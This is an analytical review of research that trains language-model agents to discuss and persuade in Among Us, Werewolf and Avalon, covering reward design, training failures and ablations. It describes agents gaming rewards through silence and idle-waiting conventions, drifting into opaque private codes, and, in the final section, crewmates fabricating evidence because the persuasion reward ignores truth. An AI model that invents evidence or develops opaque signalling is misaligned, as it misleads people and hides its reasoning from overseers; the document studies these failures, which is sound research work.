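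An agent trained on influence must therefore learn from the game's other rewards which way to shift beliefs. In Among Us, this would bring back much of the difficulty of learning from wins and losses. The speaking reward avoids that difficulty by using the impostor's identity. The influence reward doesn't depend on a fact like this, so it can also work in games where no single question decides the outcome.

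### Scoring a message by the reply it invites

In *The Stackelberg Speaker*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained language models to persuade in Werewolf, its shorter variant One Night Ultimate Werewolf, and Avalon. The title refers to an economic model in which a leader moves first and chooses its move by predicting how a follower will respond. Here the leader is the current speaker and the follower is the next.

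Their agent has two parts. A large commercial model, usually Gemini 2.5 Flash, drafts a message. It also writes three replies that it would like to hear from the next player and three that it would not. A smaller model with 7 billion parameters then rewrites the draft to be more persuasive, and only this smaller model learns. Its reward for a rewritten message *u* is

R(*u*) = Σ log P(wanted reply | *u*) − Σ log P(unwanted reply | *u*)

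The probabilities come from a third model, a frozen version of Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters that stands in for the next player. A caption in the paper instead describes the smaller model and the frozen one as copies of the same model. During training, the frozen model's input also includes the next player's secret role. If a message doubles the probability of each wanted reply and halves that of each unwanted one, the reward rises by 6 log 2, or about 4.2.

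To compare alternatives directly, the training method has the smaller model write eight versions of the message for the same moment in the same game. The frozen model scores all eight, and each version earns credit according to how far its score is above or below the group's average. This is a better way to compare a message with what else the speaker could have said than the Among Us reward. The same method could be used in Among Us, though it would take more computation, because the software could show the crewmates' models several candidate messages and survey them after each one.

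The objective in *The Stackelberg Speaker* defines success differently from the speaking reward. The speaking reward uses the game's record of who the impostor is, so a crewmate loses reward for persuading others of something false about who it is. *The Stackelberg Speaker* uses the speaker's own model to choose which replies would benefit the speaker, regardless of the truth. The same formula can therefore train both villagers and werewolves, but Sarkar and colleagues had to reverse the sign of their reward to train impostors. The Stackelberg reward also covers only the next speaker and relies on a stand-in that may react differently from the real players, whereas the speaking reward uses the beliefs of all living crewmates in the game.

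Zhang and colleagues added the rewriting model to existing agents and ran 500 matches per game, with players drawn at random from a mixed pool. The model raised each agent's overall win rate.

| Game | Existing agent | Win rate alone | Win rate with rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf | ReAct | 35.0% | 39.7% |
| Werewolf | LSPO | 38.6% | 44.7% |
| Avalon | ReAct | 48.7% | 56.4% |
| Avalon | Strategist | 57.4% | 61.3% |
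| One Night Ultimate Werewolf | ReAct | 43.1% | 45.1% |
| One Night Ultimate Werewolf | RL-ins. | 48.5% | 51.5% |

Some of these gains are small for the number of games. If the agents were drawn equally often, each filled about 580 seats in Werewolf. The 4.7-point gain for ReAct, a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and acting, would then be less than two standard errors. The evidence is stronger in a separate test with teams made up of a single kind of agent, even though it had only 50 matches per setting. A village team of ReAct agents won 18 per cent of its Werewolf games against ReAct werewolves, and 52 per cent when the rewriting model revised its messages.

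In the same test, the gain came from the half of the formula that makes wanted replies more likely. Training the model on that half alone brought the village team to 46 per cent, while training it only to make unwanted replies less likely left the team at 18 per cent, no better than before. The speaking reward can't be split this way, because a crewmate's vote probabilities add up to 1. Any belief that a message moves towards the true impostor has to come from another player or from abstaining.

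Zhang and colleagues also noticed that the trained messages grew longer, probably because extra rhetoric raised the reward. A crewmate in Among Us can't persuade listeners this way, because the game cuts messages off after 20 tokens.

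## Shortcuts and loss of language during training, and the fixes

The speaking reward is given for any string of tokens that strengthens the crewmates' belief that the true impostor is guilty, even if the string isn't in English or contains no words. In early versions of Sarkar and colleagues' training, some crewmates won almost every game without discussing anything, and others wrote messages that broke down into random tokens.

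### Communication and private conventions

If Green says that Red left the room where the body was, anyone who knows English and the rules can understand. But if a crew has settled on "hello" to mean "I saw Red do it", players from other crews will miss that meaning. Trained agents can develop private conventions like this without agreeing on them, because each agent adapts to the others' habits. Training on task reward often produces such private protocols, which *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) describes as efficient but opaque.

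Mirakhor (2026) studied how agents play with new partners in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and may give only a few hints. Agents trained on recorded games often come to depend on the conventions in those recordings, so they do well with familiar partners and fail with new ones. Among Us adds a further risk, because an opponent takes part in every discussion and can learn the conventions too.

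### Silence

When Sarkar and colleagues trained all the crewmates at the same time, the crewmates sometimes stopped talking. Each one just produced a newline character, which ends a message. The impostor wasn't learning at that stage and kept talking, so the crewmates voted for the only player who had spoken. The crewmates won nearly every game this way in the first round of self-play. The finished crewmates, which do talk, win just over half of their games against trained impostors.

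The paper doesn't explain how the habit starts. Plausibly, crewmates happen to speak a little less than the impostor, which makes speech a clue to who the impostor is. Once listeners use that clue, speaking becomes dangerous for crewmates, so they speak even less and the clue becomes more reliable.

The belief-based terms would strengthen such a habit rather than correct it. Suppose Red is the impostor, and Green, Blue and Yellow each start with a one-third belief that Red is the impostor, so their summed belief B is 1.00. All three have learned that crewmates stay silent, and they take their turns before Red.

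| Message | Green's belief | Blue's belief | Yellow's belief | B | Speaking reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 | |
| Green: blank line | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.33 | +0.33 |
| Blue: blank line | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 | +0.67 |
| Yellow: blank line | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | +1.00 |

Each blank message clears its sender, so suspicion falls on Red by elimination. Three blank messages produce the largest possible rise in B and reduce the listening loss to zero, so the discussion is perfect by every metric in the training software.

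It fails as soon as Red also produces a blank line, because all four players then look alike. If the crewmates have no evidence of their own and everyone votes at random for another player, Red is ejected in 5 of 27 cases, or about 19 per cent.

### Waiting in the first room

Crewmates also learned to stay in the starting room instead of going to their tasks. An impostor can kill only someone in the same room, so every other crewmate would witness a murder there. If the impostor walks out, it is the only player who moved, and the crewmates vote for it when a body turns up. This also gave them a nearly perfect win rate in the first round.

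By waiting, these crewmates gave up the extra reward for completing tasks, evidently because an almost certain win was worth more. But an impostor that knew the plan could wait with the others. It would then look like the other four idle players, and the crew couldn't win because it had given up on its tasks. The plan also depends on every crewmate keeping to it, because a crewmate that leaves to do its task looks exactly like the impostor.

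### One crewmate that doesn't learn

Sarkar and colleagues stopped both conventions by having one of the four crewmates in every training game use the listening-only policy with frozen parameters. The idea comes from research on ad hoc teamwork, in which agents must cooperate with teammates their designers don't control.

The frozen crewmate keeps talking, so a crew that votes for whoever speaks can no longer tell it apart from the impostor. The frozen crewmate doesn't follow that voting rule either, because it learned to judge suspects from games in which the untrained model wrote everyone's messages, so speaking was never a sign of guilt. Its presence also undermines waiting. Its listening-only policy never learned which actions are useful, so it will probably wander off, draw suspicion, and let the impostor kill it without witnesses.

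The frozen crewmate is also one of the listeners whose beliefs determine the speaking reward. It can't adapt to how its teammates use language, so they get more reward for saying things it already understands.

This protection is absent from a quarter of first discussions if the impostor picks its first victim at random, because the frozen crewmate is dead and the three survivors are all learners. It also does nothing against a convention that the frozen policy happens to share. BEACON, Mirakhor's method for Hanabi, exposes the learner to more variety. It sorts recorded games by convention, trains a specialist for each, and adapts to the current partner during play. That would take more work in Among Us, where nobody has recorded conventions to sort.

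Some habits of this kind survived in the full policy. In a sample discussion on Sarkar and colleagues' project page, Player 2 says "Both Player 4 and Player 0 are not the impostor" and then votes against Player 4, who is the impostor. Among these players, naming someone raises suspicion even when the message reads as a defence. In another sample, from the paper, a crewmate announces "Only the Imposter will speak", although everyone in that discussion speaks. The message may be a trace of the old convention or a sentence the model produced by chance.

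### Random tokens and the KL penalty

The crewmates' speech could also stop being language altogether. Sarkar and colleagues discourage this with a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For each token that the trained model π produces, the penalty is

0.05 × log(π / π₀)

where π₀ is the probability that the original model gives to the same token. Averaged over the trained model's own output, the logarithm is the divergence between the two models, and it is never negative.

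With a penalty weight of 0.05, if the trained model gives a token a probability of 0.4 where the original gives it 0.2, the penalty is a negligible 0.03. If the trained model gives a probability of 0.5 to a token that the original gives one in a million, the penalty is 0.66. Four such tokens bring the total penalty to 2.6, more than the difference in reward between winning and losing. With a weight of 0.005, the total for the same four tokens would be only 0.26.

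When Sarkar and colleagues set the weight too low, all their models trained with reinforcement learning stopped writing in English within a few iterations. The models produced random tokens that conveyed nothing in discussions, and they stopped improving at the game. Unlike silence and waiting, this failure gave them no advantage.

The plus sign in the printed formula is almost certainly a misprint. With a plus, lowering the weight would reduce the drift, but Sarkar and colleagues saw the opposite. Their poster also describes a "KL constraint to keep natural language speech".

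The penalty does little against silence, however, because a blank line is ordinary text. If the original model starts a message with a newline 5 per cent of the time, a crewmate that always does so is penalized 0.15 per turn, or 0.30 over its two turns. Winning nearly all its games instead of half raises its expected terminal reward by almost 1, which outweighs the penalty. The two failures therefore needed separate fixes.

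*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) proves that when a model writes out its reasoning and then an answer, and is rewarded only if the answer is correct, its language can move arbitrarily far from human language while its reward keeps rising. This can happen because the reward ignores the reasoning text. Training on example texts, by contrast, puts a finite limit on the drift. Messages in Among Us are a little better protected from drift than private reasoning because other players have to react to them, but this helps only if those players have learned to pay attention to messages.

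Sullivan and Koller also prove that any fixed limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. This is weaker evidence against the KL penalty than it seems, because their measure of drift covers the answer as well as the reasoning. A model that becomes surer of the right answer counts as drifting, even if its reasoning stays in plain English. They also leave open how much a given limit lowers reward in practice. In Among Us, loosening the constraint that kept the model close to English made training worse. A better policy may exist far from English, but the training didn't find it.

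Messages can drift away from ordinary language and still be useful to the agents. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes an experiment by Lee, Cho and Kiela in which this happened to agents that first learned to communicate in human language and then trained on a reward that had nothing to do with language. The result is again a private convention, which is probably harder to notice than random tokens because performance doesn't suffer.

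The problem also occurs in larger models. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) trained models of 4 and 7 billion parameters on Werewolf by having them play all sides, and they often repeated the game's instructions or mixed several languages. To fix this, the paper used GPT-5 to check whether each message was natural for a player, showed some reasoning and avoided such faults, and stopped training when too many messages failed. Without these measures, training collapsed easily. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Scripts Generation for Enhancing Imperfect-Information Reasoning in Murder Mystery Games* (2026) drops the KL penalty and uses a strong language model to score discussions, giving irrelevant messages low scores. Such judges can catch blank messages, which the KL penalty barely penalizes, but only if they evaluate messages well.

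### Menu options in the discussion

Reinforcement learning makes the menu tokens for successful actions more likely. The same network also writes the messages, and Sarkar and colleagues found that these tokens became more likely in messages too, until models used them in place of sentences.

The samples on the project page contain some leftovers of this kind, all from the impostor. It says "T go east" in one discussion and "S go east" in another, where it also says "U wait at least 6 seconds before you can kill again". Only impostors are told how long they must wait before their next kill, so this last message nearly gives away the impostor's role, but the group still ejected an innocent player.

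The fix was a world-modelling loss, which trains the model to predict the next observation it will receive from the game:

L = −log π(*o*ₜ₊₁ | τₜ, *a*ₜ)

Here *a*ₜ is the action the player has just taken and *o*ₜ₊₁ is the text the game sends next, such as a description of the new room and who is in it. This loss, which has a weight of 1.0, trains the model to predict the game's text, as in ordinary language model training. Since the observations are English sentences, the model has to keep ordinary words likely after a game history, which prevents action tokens from dominating its output.

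The KL penalty compares the trained model with the original on text the trained model generates, while the world-modelling loss trains it to predict sentences the game generates. The models learned to predict those sentences. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the paper reports a perplexity on observations of 2.4 before training and 0.28 after. Perplexity can't be lower than 1, so these figures are probably its logarithm. If so, the model's uncertainty fell from the equivalent of choosing among about 11 equally likely tokens to about 1.3.

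Sarkar and colleagues report that training the model to predict observations has two further benefits. It helps the recurrent model retain information from earlier observations. The crewmates' messages also came to resemble observations, as in "Player Green is leaving Room (0,1)", which makes them easier for an independently trained player to understand, although they can still be false.

### What a high win rate can hide

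The silent crewmates had a far better win rate than the final ones, so a win rate can't show whether agents are discussing anything. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey, makes whether agents communicate at all the first question to ask in complex environments, where they may succeed without doing so. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019) sets two conditions for communication. A speaker's signals must depend on what it has observed or intends to do (positive signalling), and a listener must change its beliefs or behaviour in response (positive listening).

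A silent crewmate meets only the second condition. Its vote depends on who speaks, but it outputs the same blank line whether or not it saw the murder. A test that measures only influence would miss this, because replacing the blank line with a word would change the votes. Replacing the impostor's words with different words would reveal more. Under the silence convention, the votes would stay the same because they depend only on who speaks.

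Another test is to add a crewmate from a separate training run. Sullivan and Koller found that runs with the same starting model and data still developed different language habits. A crew with a private code should therefore do worse with such a partner, while a crew that speaks plain English should do nearly as well as before.

Later work also measures understanding separately from winning. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* trained agents on full games of Werewolf and Avalon, rewarding them for reading other players correctly and for influencing them. It left win rate out of the reward to keep it as an independent check. In the larger Werewolf games, wins and influence could keep improving late in training even as the agents' judgements of who held which role became noisier.

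## How much win rates rose, and what raised them

A crew can win without discussing anything, so a higher win rate is hard to interpret without knowing what caused it. Sarkar and colleagues compared four versions of the crewmate, each trained on a different set of signals. The version trained on all the signals won about twice as often as the one trained only on the game's own rewards. Most of that increase came from training crewmates to identify the impostor, and it is hard to determine how much came from the speaking reward.

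### The test

All four versions used the 1.5-billion-parameter model and played in the base environment, the standard five-player game. The impostor and one of the four crewmates used the listening-only policy, so only three players used the version under test. Sarkar and colleagues trained each version three times from different random seeds. The error bars in their chart run from the lowest to the highest win rate among the three runs.

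This impostor was a weak opponent because listening-only training didn't teach it when to kill or how to mislead anyone. The comparison therefore shows how well crewmates do against an unskilled impostor that doesn't adapt to them. Impostors trained against the crewmates are a harder test.

### The order of the results

Sarkar and colleagues published the win rates as a bar chart without printed values, but they describe the order and some of the ratios.

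| Crewmate | Training signals | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, 1.5 billion | None | Under 20% |
| Untrained, 7 billion | None | Under 20%, slightly above the smaller model |
| RL-only | Game reward | Well above the untrained 7-billion model |
| Listening-only | Listening loss | Below RL plus listening |
| RL plus listening | Game reward and listening loss | Far above RL-only |
| Full policy | Game reward, listening loss and speaking reward | About twice RL-only, over three times the untrained 7-billion model |

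The paper says the full policy wins twice as often as RL-only, but Sarkar and colleagues wrote "nearly doubling" on their poster, so the ratio is best read as approximate. The highest mark on the chart's axis is 60 per cent. If the full policy wins no more often than that, RL-only wins at most about 30 per cent of its games.

Training on this game improved performance more than a larger model size did. With the game reward alone, the smaller model outperformed the 7-billion-parameter model, which has over four times as many parameters.

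### What winning alone taught

RL-only crewmates won more often but did not get better at identifying the impostor. They voted for every player with equal probability. If four survivors vote at random for one another, they eject the impostor about 19 per cent of the time and an innocent player about 56 per cent. The frozen crewmate in the test votes better than that, but it has only one vote. RL-only's extra wins probably came mostly from better moves, such as going to the right rooms and finishing tasks, which the game rewards directly.

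Sarkar and colleagues also started RL-only training from the listening-only policy, which could already identify impostors fairly well, and it quickly lost that ability. This is stronger evidence against the terminal reward for winning than a failure to learn from scratch would be. The reward only had to preserve a skill the policy already had, whereas a policy trained from scratch has to discover by chance that certain observations point to the impostor, and may fail simply because it hasn't played enough games.

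A likely reason is that moves, votes and messages all depend on the same parameters. Each update that improves movement also disturbs the votes a little, and the win or loss at the end of the game is too noisy to correct this. The listening loss corrects it at every survey, which may be why adding it to the game reward raised the win rate so sharply. The two signals also complement each other, because listening-only crewmates can name the impostor but haven't learned which actions are useful, while RL-only crewmates have the opposite problem.

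The terminal reward may teach more when the training algorithm is better at assigning credit for it. *One Model, All Roles* rewarded Werewolf players only for the outcome, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and still found that werewolves learned to back up each other's claims and deflect suspicion. Its models were larger than the Among Us model, and its training method estimated credit separately for each turn and each token. However, supporting a known partner is a different skill from working out who the enemy is, and RL-only crewmates lacked only the second.

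### How much the speaking reward added

Adding the speaking reward to RL plus listening raised the win rate further, but Sarkar and colleagues call the difference "relatively small". The headline doubling is the full policy's gain over a version that lacks both the listening loss and the speaking reward. For example, with invented numbers, if RL-only won 25 per cent of its games, RL plus listening 44 per cent and the full policy 50 per cent, the win rate would have doubled, but the speaking reward would have contributed only 6 of the 25 percentage points gained.

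Crewmates trained without the speaking reward already wrote coherent messages and often shared their suspicions, so the reward had less to add than one might expect. Sarkar and colleagues conclude that training a model to listen better also improves its speaking. This makes sense if one network does both. A network that has learned to give "vote for Red" a high probability after a certain history will probably also be more likely to write Red's name there. Naming a player draws votes to that player, so such a message helps the crew even if nobody rewarded it.

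With three runs per version, a small difference is also hard to tell from luck. If two versions were equally good, all three runs of the first would still beat all three runs of the second 1 time in 20. Sarkar and colleagues write on their project page that listening and speaking "significantly" improve win rates over RL-only and listening-only. The large gain from adding the listening loss makes that believable for listening and speaking combined, but it doesn't show how much speaking added.

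The effect of training for influence can also vary a lot from run to run. Zhang and colleagues found that rewarding wins alone rarely brought steady improvement. They then trained the same 7-billion-parameter model four times to steer other players' votes in One Night Werewolf. The share of votes that went to its chosen target rose by 7.0 percentage points in the weakest run and 26.3 in the strongest. If the speaking reward's effect varies as much, three runs give only a rough estimate of its average.

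### A thirtyfold difference in the listening weight

A bigger problem for the comparison is that the full policy differs from RL plus listening in two ways. It adds the speaking reward, and it gives the listening loss a weight of 3.0 instead of 0.1. The paper's appendix lists both weights as exceptions to the standard 0.3.

The weight on the listening loss greatly changes the balance between it and the game reward. In the first discussion of a standard game, a crewmate who survives goes through nine surveys. If training raises the probability it assigns to the impostor from 0.25 to 0.5 in all nine, its listening loss falls by 6.2. With a weight of 0.1, that counts for 0.62 in the training objective, less than a third of the 2 points between losing and winning, while with a weight of 3.0 it counts for 18.7, more than nine times those 2 points. These totals only indicate the scale, since the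 listening loss and the game reward change the model through different kinds of update.

The full policy may therefore win more often partly because it identifies the impostor better, regardless of its messages. In that case, the speaking reward contributes even less than the chart suggests. The chart could also understate the speaking reward's contribution, because a crewmate trained so heavily on listening may learn less about moving and completing tasks, and the speaking reward may have made up for that.

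A comparison of two separately tuned versions can't show what one component does. Choosing the weight separately is still a reasonable way to keep training stable and get good results from each version. The full policy may also need better listeners than the others, since the listeners determine its speaking reward.

Isolating the effect of the speaking reward would require training crewmates with and without it while keeping everything else fixed, including the listening weight, the other weights, the number of games and the frozen players. Doing this at listening weights of both 0.1 and 3.0 would also show whether the effect depends on good listeners. If training is unstable at one of these weights, the standard 0.3 could be used instead. The published comparison also lacks crewmates trained with the game and speaking rewards but no listening loss. They would probably learn little, since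 most of their listeners would be poor judges, but training them would directly test whether speaking can be trained without listening.

Another experiment would need no new training. The full policy could write every crewmate's messages while RL plus listening casts the votes, and then the two could swap roles. If the speaking reward taught crewmates to say more useful things, the extra wins should appear when the full policy writes the messages. If the heavier listening weight was responsible, they should appear when the full policy votes. Other researchers could try this because Sarkar and colleagues have released their code and models. However, messages that suit the full policy's own listeners might work less well on other listeners.

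### Wins by tasks and wins by votes

Sarkar and colleagues don't report wins by ejection and wins by tasks separately. Their explanation of the results implies that RL-only should win mainly through tasks and listening-only mainly through votes. If the speaking reward works as intended, its extra wins should come from ejections. Separate totals could test these predictions, but a single win rate is compatible with other explanations, such as the full policy having learned to finish its tasks faster.

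Better discussion can also lead to more wins by completing tasks. When the crew avoids ejecting an innocent player, the impostor needs one more kill, and the cooldown between kills gives the remaining crewmates more time to finish their tasks. It would therefore help to know how often votes were right as well as how each game ended.

AmongUs-X, a later benchmark by Mirakhor, measures these skills separately in the same game. It covers 21 families of language models and more than 8,700 games. Agents report their beliefs at fixed points during meetings, and the benchmark uses these reports to compute eight measures of detection, deception, influence and grounding. It is partly meant to test whether agents really deceive others or "merely win through other means". Crewmates could likewise win by means other than persuasion.

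### Other grids, task counts and crew sizes

Sarkar and colleagues also tested every version in settings that differed from the base environment, including some that the crewmates had not encountered in training.

| Setting | Used in training | Tested | Effect on crewmates' win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 1×3, 2×2, 2×3 | 2×1, 1×3, 2×2, 2×3, 3×2 | Small; smaller grids generally easier |
| Tasks per crewmate | 3 to 5 | 2 to 6 | Lower with more tasks |
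| Players | 5 | 4 to 6 | Higher with more players |

The versions kept roughly the same order throughout, and win rates in the unfamiliar settings followed the trend of the familiar ones, so the crewmates had not just memorised the base environment. However, the new settings differed only slightly from the training setting. A 3 by 2 grid has as many rooms as a 2 by 3 grid, and there was always exactly one impostor.

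Smaller grids help the crew because the impostor has trouble finding a victim alone. Extra tasks lower the crew's win rate because it takes longer to win by finishing them. The rate fell for every version, which suggests that even the best talkers won some of their games through tasks. But the drop could also have other causes, since extra tasks give the impostor more time to kill and make crewmates spend more time on tasks, when they see nothing.

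A larger crew can survive more mistakes. With four players, three are crewmates, and the game ends after one kill and the ejection of an innocent player, because only one crewmate is left. With five players, the crew survives that first wrong ejection but loses at the next kill, before another discussion. With six, two crewmates are still alive after the second kill, so they get another chance to identify the impostor. Part of the rise in win rate with crew size therefore comes from the rules rather than from better play.

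### Reading and influence in larger models

Zhang and colleagues separated the two skills more cleanly. They first trained models only to read other players, rewarding them for correctly identifying who was on which side from part of a game's record. In Avalon, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, rose from about 0.55 to 0.78. Accuracy rose by 0.06 to 0.11 in the other finished Avalon runs. In Werewolf, where the task was to name the wolves, five models improved by 0.09 to 0.21. The preprint's placeholder curve is for a fifth model, which had become better at spotting evil players but worse at recognising good ones in early Avalon runs.

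They also checked when accuracy improved. For Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 0.58 to 0.71 at Avalon's first mission, but from 0.41 to 0.80 at the third, after players had seen more votes and mission results. A model that had only learned to guess better in general who tends to be evil should have improved about equally at every stage. The larger gain at the third mission suggests that the model learned to use the evidence. Sarkar and colleagues could run a similar check by comparing survey answers from before and after a discussion.

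Teaching models to influence other players was harder. In the vote-steering task, the trained model played the Minion, who knows who the Werewolf is and wins if the Werewolf wins. The Minion chose an innocent target and earned a reward when the other players voted for that target and not for the Werewolf. From the first 20 training steps to the last 20, the target's share of votes rose by 28.7 points for DeepSeek-7B and 11.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B, but by only 2.1 to 5.8 points for the other three models.

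Another task, based on Avalon, used a reward that closely resembles the speaking reward. The trained player made one statement before the others voted on a proposed team. The others voted once without reading it and once after reading it, and the reward depended on the final result and on how many votes moved in the intended direction. All five models improved, by 10.6 to 21.3 points. This is good evidence that a model can learn from the change a single message causes. The task is simpler than a discussion in Among Us, though, because nobody answers the message and the decision follows immediately.

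Zhang and colleagues also tried all four combinations of reading and influence, a kind of comparison missing from the Among Us experiment. They used prompts, without training, to tell some villagers in Werewolf to keep explicit beliefs about hidden roles, some to plan how each message would affect others, some to do both, and some to do neither.

| Model | Neither | Reading only | Influence only | Both |
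|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24% | 32% | 33% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15% | 16% | 17% | 23% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21% | 30% | 12% | 34% |
| GLM-4-9B | 19% | 21% | 21.5% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 14% | 18% | 16% | 19% |

Adding influence to reading raised the villagers' win rate by 1 to 7 points, which fits the small gain from the speaking reward in Among Us. Influence without reading was riskier. It cut Qwen3-4B's win rate from 21 to 12 per cent, presumably because villagers who push harder for a wrong suspect do more damage. The speaking reward penalises pushing for a wrong suspect. Prompts and training can have different effects, so the table supports the same general pattern but doesn't show what the speaking reward did.

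### Training on full games

In their full-game runs, Zhang and colleagues trained the whole good side together. They rewarded reading, influence and some intermediate events in the game, but not winning. Win rates still rose from about 25 per cent to nearly 100 in Werewolf with six players, from about 10 to at least 95 with nine, and from almost zero to between 65 and 75 in Avalon. These increases are far larger than the doubling in Among Us and much steadier than the same group's results from rewarding wins alone.

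The results are weaker evidence than they seem that social skill leads to winning. Villagers in Werewolf win by getting rid of the wolves, and the intermediate events that could earn a reward include exiling an adversary. The influence reward likewise counts whether others follow a villager's lead in voting out a wolf. Agents that maximise these rewards will therefore win most of their games almost by definition. Zhang and colleagues didn't train a full-game version on reading alone, so their training results can't isolate the contribution of influence either.

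Private conventions could also explain the near-perfect win rates. All the players on the good side were copies of the learning model, with no frozen teammate to stop them from developing conventions like those of the first near-perfect crews in Among Us. To test whether the skills carried over, Zhang and colleagues had the trained villagers in nine-player Werewolf play 100 games against each of nine other models. The villagers' win rates ranged from 72 per cent against Kimi-K2.5 to 96 per cent against Qwen3-4B, so it is unlikely that they had just learned one opponent's weaknesses. But they were still copies of each other, so the test could not rule out a convention that only they understood. Mixing them with villagers from another model would show whether that model can understand their messages.

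Ratings of whole games suggest that play improved less than the win rate. Evaluators who didn't know which games came from the trained model gave its play an overall score of 2.52 out of 5, compared with 1.43 for the original model. Zhang and colleagues still found repetitive accusations and sudden changes of suspicion in the trained agents' games. They describe the evaluators as invited human participants but also mention an evaluator from the same model family as one of the opponents, so a language model may have supplied some of the scores.

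## Why crewmates made up evidence

Sarkar and colleagues report that full-policy crewmates sometimes lied and would "simply make up evidence" to get enough votes against the true impostor. Lying was not a training objective, but a crewmate earns the speaking reward by moving other players' beliefs towards the right suspect, and an invented sighting can shift those beliefs as much as a real one.

### What the trained crewmates said

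The untrained model invented a wider story around the game and acted out the part of a crewmate. After training, crewmates often named the impostor, usually in a direct accusation. In one discussion from the paper's appendix, Orange opens with "The Imposter is Player Green," and Purple later repeats it word for word. Neither gives a reason, but the group ejects Green, who is the impostor.

Other messages, such as "Player Green is leaving Room (0,1)", read like the game's own descriptions. If the body is in that room, the message indirectly accuses Green, because a killer has a motive to get away from the body.

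A few messages draw on the discussion itself. In a sample on the project page, Player 1 calls Player 3 a fraud for not answering anyone's questions. Nobody had asked Player 3 a question, but it had just said it didn't have to contribute, so the accusation had some basis.

It is harder to tell whether a reported sighting is real. The appendix presents one discussion as an example of agents sharing evidence they observed. In it, Red says it thinks it sees Purple, the impostor, leaving room (0,0). The transcript contains only the discussion, so readers can't check this claim against what Red saw earlier. The three survivors then received one vote each, so nobody was voted out despite Red's report.

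### Murders that never happened

In another discussion, Yellow has found Purple's body in room (2,0), and Red is the impostor. Green begins with "I don't know." Red accuses Green. On its second turn, Green says the body is in room (1,0) and that Red killed Blue. The room is wrong, and Blue is alive and has already spoken once. Blue speaks next and says it believes Red is the impostor. Yellow agrees, and the group ejects Red.

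Green reached the right conclusion but supported it with false evidence. It may still have had a good reason to suspect Red, which it didn't mention. Green knew it was innocent, and an impostor has more reason than a crewmate to accuse an innocent player.

In four of the six discussions in the appendix, a crewmate accuses someone of killing a player who is alive and taking part in the meeting.

| Crewmate's claim | Body actually found | Accused player's role | Result |
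|---|---|---|---|
| Green: Red killed Blue | Purple | Impostor | Red ejected |
| Yellow: Orange killed Red | Blue | Impostor | Orange ejected |
| Purple: Pink killed Orange | Red | Impostor | Orange, who was innocent, ejected |
| Pink: Red may have killed Purple | Green | Crewmate | Nobody ejected |

Sarkar and colleagues chose these discussions as representative samples, so four out of six isn't an estimate of how often crewmates make up evidence. They don't report how many messages contained false evidence.

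Invented evidence can also get an innocent player ejected. In the project-page sample where the group votes out Player 0, Player 4 opens the discussion by accusing Player 0 of having claimed to know the most. Player 0 couldn't have claimed anything yet, because only one of the five players was dead, so this was the first discussion of the game.

### The effect of a name

Naming a player tends to draw votes to that player, and Sarkar and colleagues think this happens even when the message defends the player. In their example, Player 2 sent a message clearing Player 4 and Player 0, then voted against Player 4.

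One transcript is weak evidence for that. Player 0 had already accused Player 4 in the opening message, which could explain Player 2's vote. The denial also named Player 0, whom the group didn't eject.

The third claim in the table may be another instance. In its last message, Purple names Pink as the killer and Orange as the victim, then votes against Orange. If Purple's model reacts more to players' names than to what is said about those players, the message could have raised its suspicion of both Orange and Pink. But Pink had also accused Orange, and we can't tell from the transcript whether the message or the accusation led to the vote.

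An experimenter could use a saved discussion to separate the effect of naming a player from the effect of what is said about them. The software would insert "Player 4 is the impostor" in one copy and "Player 4 is not the impostor" in another, then run the belief survey on both. If the listeners' belief in Player 4's guilt rose by similar amounts, the name would be responsible for most of the effect. The other details in an accusation might then have little influence on listeners, and training would give agents no incentive to correct them.

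### From the reward to false evidence

The argument that the speaking reward encourages invented evidence has three premises:

1. A speaker's reward depends only on how far the living crewmates' belief in the true impostor changes.
2. Listeners respond to features of a message other than its truth.
3. The speaker suspects the right player more often than chance.

If all three hold, training favours the most convincing accusation a crewmate can make, whether or not the evidence in it is real.

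The first premise is true by design, because the reward formula has no term for whether a message is accurate. The software records what each player has seen, so the designers could have added one. The second is true to some extent in any game like this, because a crewmate who was in another room can't tell a real sighting from an invented one described in the same words. The third matters because a convincing accusation against the wrong player moves belief away from the impostor and reduces the speaker's reward.

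Green earns as much for saying that Red left the room where the body was if Green saw it as if Green made it up, so the argument doesn't imply that crewmates will prefer lies to true statements. The incentive to invent is strongest for a crewmate who has some reason to suspect a player but no sighting to report, so false evidence should be more common among crewmates who didn't see the killer than among those who did. Sarkar and colleagues could test this by comparing messages with the speakers' histories.

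Zhang and colleagues warn that rewarding persuasion may increase an agent's influence without making beliefs more truthful. They recommend checking whether the agent understands the situation, whether its message has the intended effect, and whether that effect serves a worthwhile goal. The Among Us training covers all three to some degree. The listening loss rewards understanding, and the speaking reward encourages a useful effect because it counts only belief in the true impostor, but neither requires the evidence to be true.

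### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a listener gives each of three suspects a one-third probability of being the impostor. An accusation adds 0.30 to the accused player's probability and takes 0.15 from each of the other two. The speaker earns 0.30 if the accused is the impostor and otherwise loses 0.15, because the real impostor's probability has fallen by that amount.

Let *p* be the probability that the speaker has accused the right player. The expected reward is

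0.30*p* − 0.15(1 − *p*) = 0.45*p* − 0.15

If adding an invented sighting doubles the shift, to +0.60 for the accused and −0.30 for each of the others, the expected reward also doubles.

| Probability that the accused is the impostor | Plain accusation | With an invented sighting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −0.06 | −0.12 |
| 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | +0.075 | +0.15 |
| 0.60 | +0.12 | +0.24 |
| 0.90 | +0.255 | +0.51 |

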